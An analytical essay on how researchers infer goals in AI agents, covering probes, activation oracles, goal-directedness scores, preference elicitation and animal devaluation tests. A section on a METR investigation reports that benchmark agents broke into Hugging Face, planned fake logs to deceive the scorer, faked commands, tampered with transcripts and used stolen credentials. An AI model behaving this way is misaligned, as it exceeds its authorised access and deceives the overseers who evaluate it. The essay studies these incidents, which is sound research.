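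One unit was active when Claude was sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone using it at the time. The unit might correspond to an explicit goal, *I will be sycophantic*, which would have a satisfaction condition, or to a trait that represents nothing and so has none. Amplifying the unit wouldn't show which it is, because strengthening either one would produce more flattery.

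Causal tracing finds the activations in a language model that matter most to a sentence it produces. Kevin Meng and his co-workers applied it to GPT-J's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. By editing the layer they identified, researchers could get the model to say the tower was in Rome and to advise people who wanted to see it to fly there. Chalmers suggests the method might extend to goals if researchers traced sentences beginning "My goal is that". They would then find what makes the model produce such a sentence, which may not be what makes it act.

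### Asking a second model

Another approach is to train a second language model to answer questions about the target model's activations. The best-known version is LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes its training. The target model reads a "control prompt" designed to give it an attribute, such as a persona or a goal, and the researchers record its activations. The second model then learns to answer questions about the attribute from those activations.

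For instance, the control prompt might tell the target model to act as a salesperson trying to sell a bicycle. If the question is what the model is aiming for, the correct answer would be that it wants to sell the user a bicycle. This answer looks just like an entry in a thought log, but a separate language model writes both the prompts and the correct answers. No one checks whether the target model has acquired the goal, so the second model learns from these answers to report what the prompt said.

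*Activation oracles* are a more general tool of the same kind. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem in evaluating them. An oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. In the salesperson example, it could work out that the prompt mentioned selling a bicycle and infer the rest. Its answer would be right, but anyone who had read the prompt could have given the same answer.

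A better test uses information that isn't in the text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested oracles on models that had undergone further training, where the activations encoded the answer but the context didn't contain it. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. This setup removes the easiest shortcut, which is reading the answer from the text, and the researchers know what the further training was meant to instil. That intended result is a good label for a piece of knowledge but weaker evidence of a goal, since a model can learn something other than what its training was for, as the CoinRun agents did.

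According to *Building Better Activation Oracles*, current oracles also hallucinate, give vague answers and lack a way to verify that their answers are faithful to the activations. The paper proposes partial remedies, including better training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that LatentQA could not be reproduced from its released code and trained model. The researchers sensibly didn't count this as evidence against the method, because a broken copy would fail even if the method works.

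They instead used a simpler technique, taking a model's activations on a scientific paper and inserting them into a prompt for the same model. When they asked for the document's topic, the model's reply was that the document was empty. When they had the model continue a scientific abstract, the output contained information about the topic. A reply that a model has no particular goal could likewise depend on the question's wording.

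A second model, like a probe, will tend to give the kind of answers it was trained to give. If it has learned to complete "The model wants" with phrases such as "to sell the user a bicycle", it might describe an agent that merely likes red as wanting to reach something red.

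## Reading goals from behaviour, choices and stated reasoning

Outsiders usually can't probe the activations of a company's newest model, but they can watch what it does, ask it to choose between outcomes and read the reasoning it writes. Researchers have used all three kinds of evidence to attribute goals to agents. As with probes, the answers are propositions partly because of how researchers ask the question.

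### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts behaviour

Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a score. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. To score the hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese, a researcher would do the following:

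1. Give getting the cheese a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This assumes only that the mouse pursues the cheese with some degree of skill. Here the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), where a higher β means more skill.
3. Choose the β that best predicts what the mouse actually did. Here it is ln 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8.
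4. Average the logarithms of the probabilities that this prediction gives to the mouse's moves, and subtract the same average for a coin flip.

score = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that one could make the score negative in such cases. Without that change, a high score shows that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, not that the mouse wants it.

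The researcher supplies the proposition at the first step, by choosing whether the mouse gets the cheese as the variable to study. A variable with two values amounts to a proposition and its negation. If nobody knows the right utility function, an algorithm can search for the one that best predicts the mouse's behaviour, but this variable effectively allows only three: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers missing it or is indifferent. The search could not discover that the mouse likes yellow things unless the researcher had also included a variable for colour.

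MacDermott and colleagues accept that a score can be misleadingly low when the researcher leaves out the variable that matters. It can also be trivially high when the variable is the agent's own actions, because any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation then gets the maximum score. So they don't think scoring a language model by the text it outputs would be very informative.

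One of their experiments shows that the goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour can be narrower than the one it was rewarded for. An agent crosses a grid of 4 by 10 squares towards a goal in the top right corner, avoiding a cliff. The researchers extended the goal region from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and calculated the best behaviour for each size. As the region grew, the score for the actual reward fell, since hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when the algorithm could choose the utility function, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a function that rewarded only those predicted its moves better.

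This agent got its reward for reaching any goal square, but its behaviour suggested that only the nearest ones would do. Millie's case was the reverse, because the report that she wanted milk covered drinks she would have refused. In both cases, we learn what the satisfaction condition is by removing the usual option, for example by blocking the nearest goal squares.

The score also tends to pick out both means and ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the agent's score for that variable is at least as high as its score for the outcome. An agent pursuing a result next week must therefore also appear to pursue something tomorrow. If a robot can open a chest only by moving a key, its score for the key's position will be at least as high as its score for the chest being open. A researcher who picked the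 highest score might record a goal about the key when the robot cared only about the chest.

### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that reaches the cheese only slightly more often than chance may not care much about it, or may have a poor sense of smell. Arghal and colleagues point out that persistent failure can come from a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

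goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a language model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

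Suppose towers built at random average 15 cm, simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. The model's goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly could still score 1 if its towers were as tall as its measurements allowed.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 on this task and three others, in which the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tallest-tower task the researchers could not be certain that they fell short at all. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a general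 tendency.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its abilities.

The method assumes that a model uses its abilities more fully on the small tasks that measure them than on the large task. If a model underused its abilities equally on both, the researchers would mistake this for a lack of ability and give the model a score of 1.

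Everitt and colleagues also tested only the goal they wrote into the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing the tower goal only weakly, or it may have learned in training to keep its answers short and finish promptly. They compare this to animals trading off a goal against saving energy. A low score therefore doesn't establish that a model lacks goals, since it may have another goal that wasn't tested. The instruction to build a tower "as high as possible" also doesn't specify a height at which the goal is satisfied.

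### This cheese or any cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Their most serious objection is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece. It may want to eat the cheese now, or be willing to claim it now and eat it later. If its goal is to obtain cheese, it isn't clear whether legal ownership would count as obtaining it.

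They suppose that a goal is a set of propositions, such as {*I eat cheese*}. It is then hard to distinguish an agent with that goal from one whose goal contains one more proposition, such as {*I eat cheese*, *I eat it today*}. A similar problem arises when one proposition entails another, as *I eat cheddar* entails *I eat cheese*. If the mouse only ever finds cheddar and always eats it the same day, all these goals predict its behaviour equally well.

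We could run an experiment for each of these questions, such as replacing the cheddar with another cheese or offering the mouse cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow. But there will always be another question, as there was about Jamie's rug. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system.

That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. The score depends on which variables the researcher chose, but once those are fixed, everyone who does the calculation for the 80% mouse will get 0.19. Behaviour can also rule out many propositions about an agent's goal, even if it may never single out one. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed their grids, and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant difference in how well their model navigated. A habit of moving right would have shown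 up when they reflected the grids.

Another objection, from Rajcic and Søgaard, is that in a maze with no cheese, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random can't be distinguished from pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores 0 for something it can't affect, which Rajcic and Søgaard take to mean that all behaviour in such a maze is equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a mouse in a maze without cheese has had no chance to provide any.

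Rajcic and Søgaard's point about other agents is harder to answer. When two mice compete for the same cheese, a mouse that moves away from it may be bad at following a scent or may be bluffing. To decide which, we need to know what that mouse believes about the other, including what it thinks the other believes. They note that the methods for calculating this become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

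Rajcic and Søgaard also draw on research into how mice learn tasks. They report that one group found that mice represent their progress through a familiar task and need not explicitly represent the goal to reach it. We might predict such a mouse's behaviour perfectly by assuming that it wants the cheese, even if no state inside it had the content *I have the cheese*.

### Choosing between sentences

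In choice experiments, researchers ask a model directly what it would prefer. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

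The resulting preferences have propositions as their objects because the questionnaire presents every option as a sentence about how the world might be. A model that was simply drawn to parrots would presumably also choose the sentence about receiving one. It is also unclear what a language model takes "you" to mean in that sentence. The model can't keep a parrot, so its answer might reflect what it expects a person to want.

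Models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treat the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next. In the model they use, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the utility of an outcome *x* follows a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and standard deviation σ(*x*). The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is then

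P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *z*. The researchers look for the means and standard deviations that best match the model's choices.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parrot has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and property rights for AIs have a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference in means is 0.8, and the square root of the summed variances is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Since Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, the model should choose the parrot about 79% of the time. If both standard deviations were twice as large, it should choose the parrot Φ(0.4), or about 66%, of the time. As with Millie's drinks, the zero point is arbitrary, so the −0.3 doesn't show that the model dislikes the idea of AIs owning property.

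Mazeika and colleagues found that these utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The largest models also named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. Their ranking therefore affects more than their answers of "A" or "B", though the open questions still tested only what the models said they would do.

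Another experiment bears on whether such utilities can be accurate or inaccurate. The researchers described 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two endings. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time, and the other 20%. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states were close to the values calculated from rewards for the endings and the probabilities of reaching them. The match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. These utilities look like value estimates in reinforcement learning, and could be inaccurate in the same way.

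### What averaging hides

The order of the options can influence a model's answer, so Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the results. This prevents a habit of answering "A" from looking like a preference for the outcome listed first, but it also hides how much the order affected the answers. Suppose one model chooses the parrot 80% of the time in either position, while another chooses it every time as option A but only 60% of the time as option B. Both have a combined figure of 80%, although the second model's choice depends heavily on the order. A model that always answers "A" has a combined figure of 50%, as does one that compares the outcomes and favours neither.

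Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models were more decisive and more consistent across variations of the same comparison. This is evidence that their preferences survive some changes of wording, but weaker evidence of how strongly the models would hold them outside the experiment. The models had to choose even if they had no preference, and a model could produce a consistent ranking by following a fixed rule for answering such questions, without caring about any of the outcomes.

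Some of the study's most striking findings also depend on a further calculation. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve to each country:

U(*N* lives) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Suppose *a* is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. One life in Japan then has the same utility as *N* lives in the United States when ln *N* = 2.3, so *N* is about 10. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. This rate summarises a pattern in many answers about different numbers of people, so GPT-4o need not have represented the proposition that ten American lives are worth one Japanese life.

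According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's population to another's when asked outright, which conflicts with its choices. The model might have learned this denial in training, and the exchange rate implied by its choices might come partly from being forced to choose. Neither the denial nor the choices are automatically a better guide to what the model would do if lives depended on it.

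### Inferring a motive from records

Agents based on language models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can contain whole sentences about what the agent is trying to do, so the researcher doesn't have to propose a goal or write a list of outcomes. Inferring a goal from thousands of such sentences still takes a good deal of interpretation.

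METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why hundreds of AI agents joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

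Each exercise asked an agent to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. An obvious guess would be that the agents broke in to steal the answers. METR concluded instead that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Several facts support this:

- Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any of their exercises, so they didn't need to steal it.
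- Many were already confident that their own exercise was impossible to solve in the intended way, so a legitimate solution was not what they were looking for.
- They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in any other way. What they lacked was a way to make a flag look legitimate.
- The break-in grew out of projects for deceiving the scorer, and agents hoped that records of other test runs at Hugging Face would show how it worked.

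The belief about the scorer was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on any check of the transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Without knowing about this belief, an observer would find it hard to explain why agents that already had the answers went to so much trouble. Observers of the CoinRun agent had to guess its beliefs and its goal together from where it ran, but here the messages and chains of thought gave the investigators separate evidence of what the agents believed.

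Learning how the scorer works is presumably a means to something else, and the records fit several propositions about what that is.

| What the agents may have wanted | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| To complete the exercise as instructed | In the first hours, many worked together on valid solutions | They went on to cheat while recognising that this was outside their task |
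| To have the scorer pass them | They researched how to fake a legitimate flag | Some risked failing their own exercise to gain information for others |
| To have the other agents pass too | They took those risks, and were generally inclined to help their "peers" | Some of the agents that took them had little left to lose |
| To do what other agents asked | They often carried out assignments from the board | Some started projects that nobody had assigned |

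A reader commenting on one investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests a simpler explanation. On this account, the system was trying very hard to complete the task, and influencing the evaluator can become a useful way to do that. This is compatible with METR's conclusion if "complete the task" means getting a pass from the scorer, but not if it means following the instructions, which said that only the specified weakness counted.

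Different rows may be right for different agents. METR mentions that the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions, and that one researcher said they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Which row is right matters for predicting what an agent would do next, because an agent that wants a pass should stop once it has one, while an agent that wants to help its peers would carry on.

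### How far to trust a chain of thought

There is some reason to believe what these agents wrote. They discussed deception openly, including plans to create a fake log of their own actions for the scorer to find. An agent writing its reasoning to impress a reader would presumably have left these plans out. The agents also showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read them. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought.

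An agent's stated reasoning can include one motive and omit others. In one transcript from Everitt and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then went ahead without doing so. Someone who read only as far as that remark might record accurate measurement as its goal. Whatever outweighed that goal doesn't appear in the text.

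The record of what agents did can also be unreliable. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command while something else happened. The investigators found only small tests, but could not rule out subtler cases.

The transcripts were also too long for three people to read. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't clearly identify this as deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them,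 but weren't confident that they would have noticed. METR's account of the motive therefore depends partly on one model's interpretation of what other agents wrote.

An experiment would have helped show what the agents wanted. If agents in the same situation learned that nothing would check their transcripts, those that only wanted a pass should submit their flags and leave Hugging Face alone. But the investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

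### Does "I want" mean anything here?

Using an agent's own words as evidence of its goals seems to assume that the words mean something when the agent produces them. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain kinds of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of those kinds. If they are right, a chatbot that produces the words "I want to help you" hasn't reported a desire, truly or falsely.

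This would undermine self-reports as testimony, but not as evidence. We can infer a fire from smoke, even though smoke doesn't mean anything in the literal sense. If agents that write "find out how the scorer works" reliably go on to look for information about the scorer, the sentence helps us predict what they will do, whether or not they meant it. The investigators could check many such sentences against what the agents did next. A chatbot's statement that it wants to help is harder to check, because so many kinds of behaviour would be consistent with it.

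Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a less drastic view, on which language models are like photocopiers or printing presses. They first defend it by arguing that even new text can get its meaning from the human writing the model learned from. On this view, a chatbot's "I want to help you" has its ordinary meaning but doesn't express the chatbot's own desire, just as a sentence in a novel doesn't express a desire of the library that holds it.

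Lederman and Mahowald think the library view has trouble with cases where a model seems to refer to something new. The agents in the Hugging Face incident may be an example, since they made up names for themselves and used them to ask one another for help. No human author had used those names for those agents, so a defender of the view would have to explain how the names came to refer to them.

### Asking for the best interpretation

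Interpretationism, the approach of Davidson, Lewis and Dennett, could avoid these disputes. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied it to chatbots in 2025. On this view, a chatbot's desires are whichever ones make the best sense of its behaviour, including what it writes. It can therefore want something without meaning what it says or having an inner sentence that describes its goal.

If a chatbot usually gives people what they ask for, an interpreter might say that it wants to help them, that it wants them to approve of its answers, or that it wants to follow instructions. To choose between these explanations, the interpreter looks for cases where the goals would lead to different behaviour. For example, when someone shows the chatbot a bad poem they had written and asks for an honest opinion, it would criticise the poem if it wanted to help and praise it if it wanted approval. If it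 praises the poem but criticises a similar one when the user says that somebody else wrote it, the desire for approval becomes the better explanation.

Several interpretations of an agent's goals may pass every such test, as Quine's argument about "gavagai" suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that we should expect this on Dennett's approach, because different interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. For example, a programmer might best predict a chatbot's behaviour by supposing that it wants its code to pass the tests, while a safety researcher might do better by supposing that it wants approval.

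Another difficulty is that any behaviour fits some combination of desires. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, as we would expect if it wanted the tallest tower but also wanted to finish quickly, or if it wanted only a fairly tall tower. An interpreter can always add a desire to explain past behaviour, so an added desire is justified only if it also predicts other behaviour. A desire to finish quickly, for example, predicts more measurements when the prompt says there is no hurry.

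Critics can also object that interpretation makes desires too easy to attribute, since saying that a thermostat "wants the room to be at 70 degrees" helps us predict what it does. To assess whether ChatGPT has beliefs and desires, Goldstein and Levinstein ask for more than useful predictions, and examine its internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. An interpretationist who relies on behaviour alone could reply that the thermostat's one desire explains very little, whereas a chatbot's desires would help explain its conduct in thousands of different conversations.

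That reply is about how much an attribution explains, not what form it takes. If a chatbot were simply fond of poetry, an interpreter could still predict many of its answers by attributing to it a desire that the conversation be about poems.

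## How a preference gets misdescribed as a proposition, and how to test for it

A chatbot's fondness for poetry is hard to distinguish from a desire about its conversations, because a chatbot mostly has conversations. The difference is easier to see in two hypothetical robots that can move around.

### Two robots and a charging dock

Two robots carry boxes around a warehouse, and both have learned to drive to a charging dock with a blue lamp above it. One, the charge-seeker, wants to be charged. The other, the light-follower, likes the lamp. It stops beside the light, and its battery charges because the dock is underneath. Throughout training, the lamp stayed above the dock and every trip began with a low battery, so the robots always did the same thing.

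A researcher trains a probe on each robot's activations to predict whether the dock is ahead. Suppose the light-follower has a state that correctly tracks whether the lamp is ahead in 980 out of 1,000 camera images. The lamp is ahead in exactly the images where the dock is, so the same state also predicts the dock correctly in 980 images. If the charge-seeker has an equally reliable state for the dock itself, both probes score 98%. Watching the robots doesn't distinguish them either, because both drive to the dock and they behave differently only when conditions change.

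| Situation | Charge-seeker | Light-follower |
|---|---|---|
| Low battery, lamp on the dock | Goes to the dock | Goes to the dock |
| Low battery, lamp on a bare wall | Goes to the dock, or tries the wall and leaves | Goes to the wall and stays |
| Full battery, lamp on the dock | Carries on working | Goes to the dock |
| Low battery, lamp switched off | Looks for the dock | Has nothing to approach |

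The charge-seeker might try the wall because it has learned to find the dock by its lamp. It would then have a false belief about where the dock is, and the robots would behave differently only after they arrived, when the charge-seeker would leave because it received no charge.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if it separates two candidate goals. In one of its maze games, the intended goal is to collect chests, and a rival goal also rewards collecting keys. Most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely separate these goals, because an agent that values keys collects them too early but still goes on to the chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours to collect keys.

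Langosco and colleagues had run a similar test on an agent that was rewarded only for opening chests, which used up one key per chest. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. This is evidence against the agent having a goal of opening chests as soon as possible. But a desire to have every key, an attraction to keys and a habit of picking them up would all lead to the same detours, so a level can distinguish between some explanations but not others.

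### A belief about the goal

Suppose someone records the probe's output in a thought log as "Goal: reach the dock". The probe was trained on labels for the dock's location, but the entry describes the robot's goal. A reader of the log would expect the charge-seeker to drive to the dock whenever the entry appears. With a full battery, the charge-seeker still registers that the dock is ahead and drives past it. The "goal" squares that Arghal and colleagues decoded are easy to misread in the same way.

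A model can also represent what its goal is supposed to be. *Technical Report* (2025) studies whether language model agents drift from their goals by having them play a portfolio manager called Fortuna AI. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated its mandate after more than 100,000 tokens of interaction that included pressure to abandon it. It wrote that it should focus only on maximising returns and ignore emissions as long as the firm managed less than $5 billion. We can check whether this restatement is accurate by comparing it with the instructions, but we would have to look at what the model buys to find out whether it has the goal.

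### Drawn to the lamp

An observer who has seen the light-follower only in training will report that it wants to be charged. That report fails when the lamp moves to the wall. Langosco and colleagues produced a comparable failure by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then giving it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Anyone who had reported that the agent wanted to reach the line would have predicted the opposite, or at least would not have known which to expect.

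A propositionalist can repair the report by saying that the agent wanted to reach something yellow, or that the light-follower wants to be beside the lamp. The new proposition correctly predicts that the robot will go to the wall. However, a desire usually guides behavior while its proposition is false, so the repaired report also predicts that the robot will look for the lamp when it can't see it. If the lamp attracts the robot only while its camera picks up the light, the robot will have nothing to pursue once the lamp is switched off.

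Some attractions would survive that test. Grzankowski (2016) points out in *Attitudes Towards Objects* that attitudes to objects combine with beliefs to guide behaviour. Someone who fears Sally and believes she is in the next room will probably stay out of it. Similarly, a robot that liked the lamp and remembered where it was might go and find it. Its trips would give us little reason to attribute a liking to the robot rather than a standing desire to be near the lamp. But the liking might also lead the robot to choose the brighter of two lamps once it was beside one.

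Grzankowski adds that these attitudes depend on how someone represents the object. Lex Luthor can fear Superman without fearing Clark Kent, although they are the same man. A log entry such as "likes the lamp" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether the robot likes it as a lamp or as something blue.

### Enough charge or more charge

It is easy to mistake a ranking of states for a target state. Psychologists call the mismatch between an animal's internal state and a stable one *drive*, as when the animal is short of food. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes agents that act to reduce drive, and a variant in which only a mismatch in one direction counts. The table applies both ideas to robots' battery charge, using invented numbers, and adds a robot that always prefers more charge. Each robot prefers the charge level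 with the lowest number.

| What the robot minimises | 40% charge | 80% charge | 95% charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 80% in either direction | 40 | 0 | 15 |
| Shortfall below 80% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from 100% | 60 | 20 | 5 |

All three robots make the same choice between any two charge levels up to 80%, such as choosing 80% over 40%. A researcher who offers only those levels might report that each robot wants its battery to be at 80%, and would then expect each one to leave the dock at that level. But the third robot stays until 100%, and it stops there only because the battery is full. With a second battery, it might well keep charging.

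The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices are also rankings, which is a separate issue from how much those choices vary with the order of the options. The Fortuna mandate does set an end point of $5 billion. But a model could repeat that figure correctly and still go on maximising returns at $6 billion, so the informative part of such an experiment is what the model does after reaching $5 billion.

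### A well-worn route

Now suppose the charge-seeker has driven from the same shelf to the same dock ten thousand times, and a low battery has come to trigger a fixed series of turns. It still seems to want a charge, so we would expect it to stop making the trip if charging became useless or harmful, but it wouldn't stop. As Everitt and colleagues explain, psychologists regard habitual behaviour as relatively insensitive to the value of its outcome, while goal-directed behaviour selects actions by their outcomes. Psychologists have used this difference to test animals, which can't report what they want.

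### Spoiling the outcome

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. To make the pellets unattractive to some of the rats, they injected those rats with lithium chloride, which causes illness, after they had eaten the pellets. A comparison group received the pellets and the illness at separate times. Over several rounds, the first group came to eat fewer pellets than the second.

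Both groups could then press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. The rats that had come to associate pellets with illness pressed less. Since no pellets came, they could not have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Rats pressing only out of habit would have continued as before, so these rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing led to pellets and that pellets were no longer worth having.

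An engineer could do something similar with the robots by charging them from a faulty cable that damages their batteries. Once the robots had learned to avoid charging, the engineer would release them near the dock with its power off. The charge-seeker should stay away, while the light-follower should go to the lamp as usual.

Rats sometimes fail this test while behaving in a way that looks quite intelligent. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for food given each stimulus. After the experimenters paired the food with illness, the rats still mostly chose the correct lever, and pressed it about as much as rats that still liked the food. They pressed less only once pressing delivered the food again. A robot that takes the right route from each of several shelves could likewise be running several habits.

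Neither result of the test is conclusive. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats fell ill only once after having sucrose. Those rats kept pressing the lever unless they had tasted sucrose again before the test. The rats that kept pressing may not yet have discovered that they disliked sucrose, in which case they were pursuing an outcome they still valued. However, experiments by Robert Rescorla found an effect of devaluation without the second taste.

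To investigate the disagreement, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. They made half of the rats ill immediately afterwards and the other half six hours later, when the illness would not put them off the sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as much. In another experiment, letting rats taste the sucrose again reduced the first action but not the second.

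Balleine and colleagues think that the action closest to the reward is influenced by a Pavlovian process, in which signals of food become attractive in themselves. If so, a drop in responding does not prove that the animal was acting for the sake of the outcome. The light-follower could pass the test for the same reason. If the robot received the damaging charge beside the blue lamp, it might come to avoid the lamp itself and stop visiting the dock, even though it had never wanted a charge. The engineer should therefore deliver the damaging charge by cable, away from the lamp.

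The agent's design matters as well, because a model-free agent, unlike a planner, has to repeat the trip before it lowers its earlier estimates. Training may matter too. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* found that devaluation reduced lever pressing in two groups of rats but had no detectable effect in a third, which had worked for sucrose mixed with ethanol on a time-based schedule. But the direct comparisons between groups were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the groups differed.

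### Breaking the link between action and outcome

We can also keep the outcome just as attractive but make the action unnecessary. In the laboratory, an animal still gets food, but pressing the lever no longer makes food more likely. In the warehouse, the owners could install wireless power that charges every robot wherever it is. The charge-seeker would then have no reason to visit the dock, but the light-follower would keep going there.

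*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) applied this test, which comes from animal psychology, to a simulated learning agent. The agent has two policies. One adjusts quickly to reward, and the other gradually comes to mirror the first, because the agent's training favours behaviour with a short description. When the link between action and reward was broken early on, the agent soon stopped responding. The longer it had trained with reward before the break, the more slowly it stopped.

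So an agent can become less flexible through more training of the same kind. A developer who tested an agent early and recorded its goal as an outcome might find that record out of date a few weeks later, even though the reward function hadn't changed. An agent may also be slow to stop because it still wants the outcome and is slow to notice that its actions no longer affect it. We would want separate evidence about what such an agent had learned before calling it habitual.

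### Offering another way

A third test blocks the usual route and provides a different one. If something blocks the dock and the robot knows that a cable in the next room would charge it, a charge-seeker should use the cable, while a light-follower has no reason to. The Sokoban agent from Bush and colleagues behaved similarly when it took the long route and still solved the level, although the researchers had caused this by editing its plan.

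A refusal is hard to interpret because desires can be ways-specific, as Grant and Phillips-Brown argue of Millie's desire for milk. A charge-seeker that ignores the cable may want to be charged gently at the dock, or may doubt that the cable works. Acceptance is also ambiguous if the cable's socket has a blue light on it, because the agent may be attracted to the light. Any new route will share some features with the old one, and the experimenter has to check that none of them attracts the agent.

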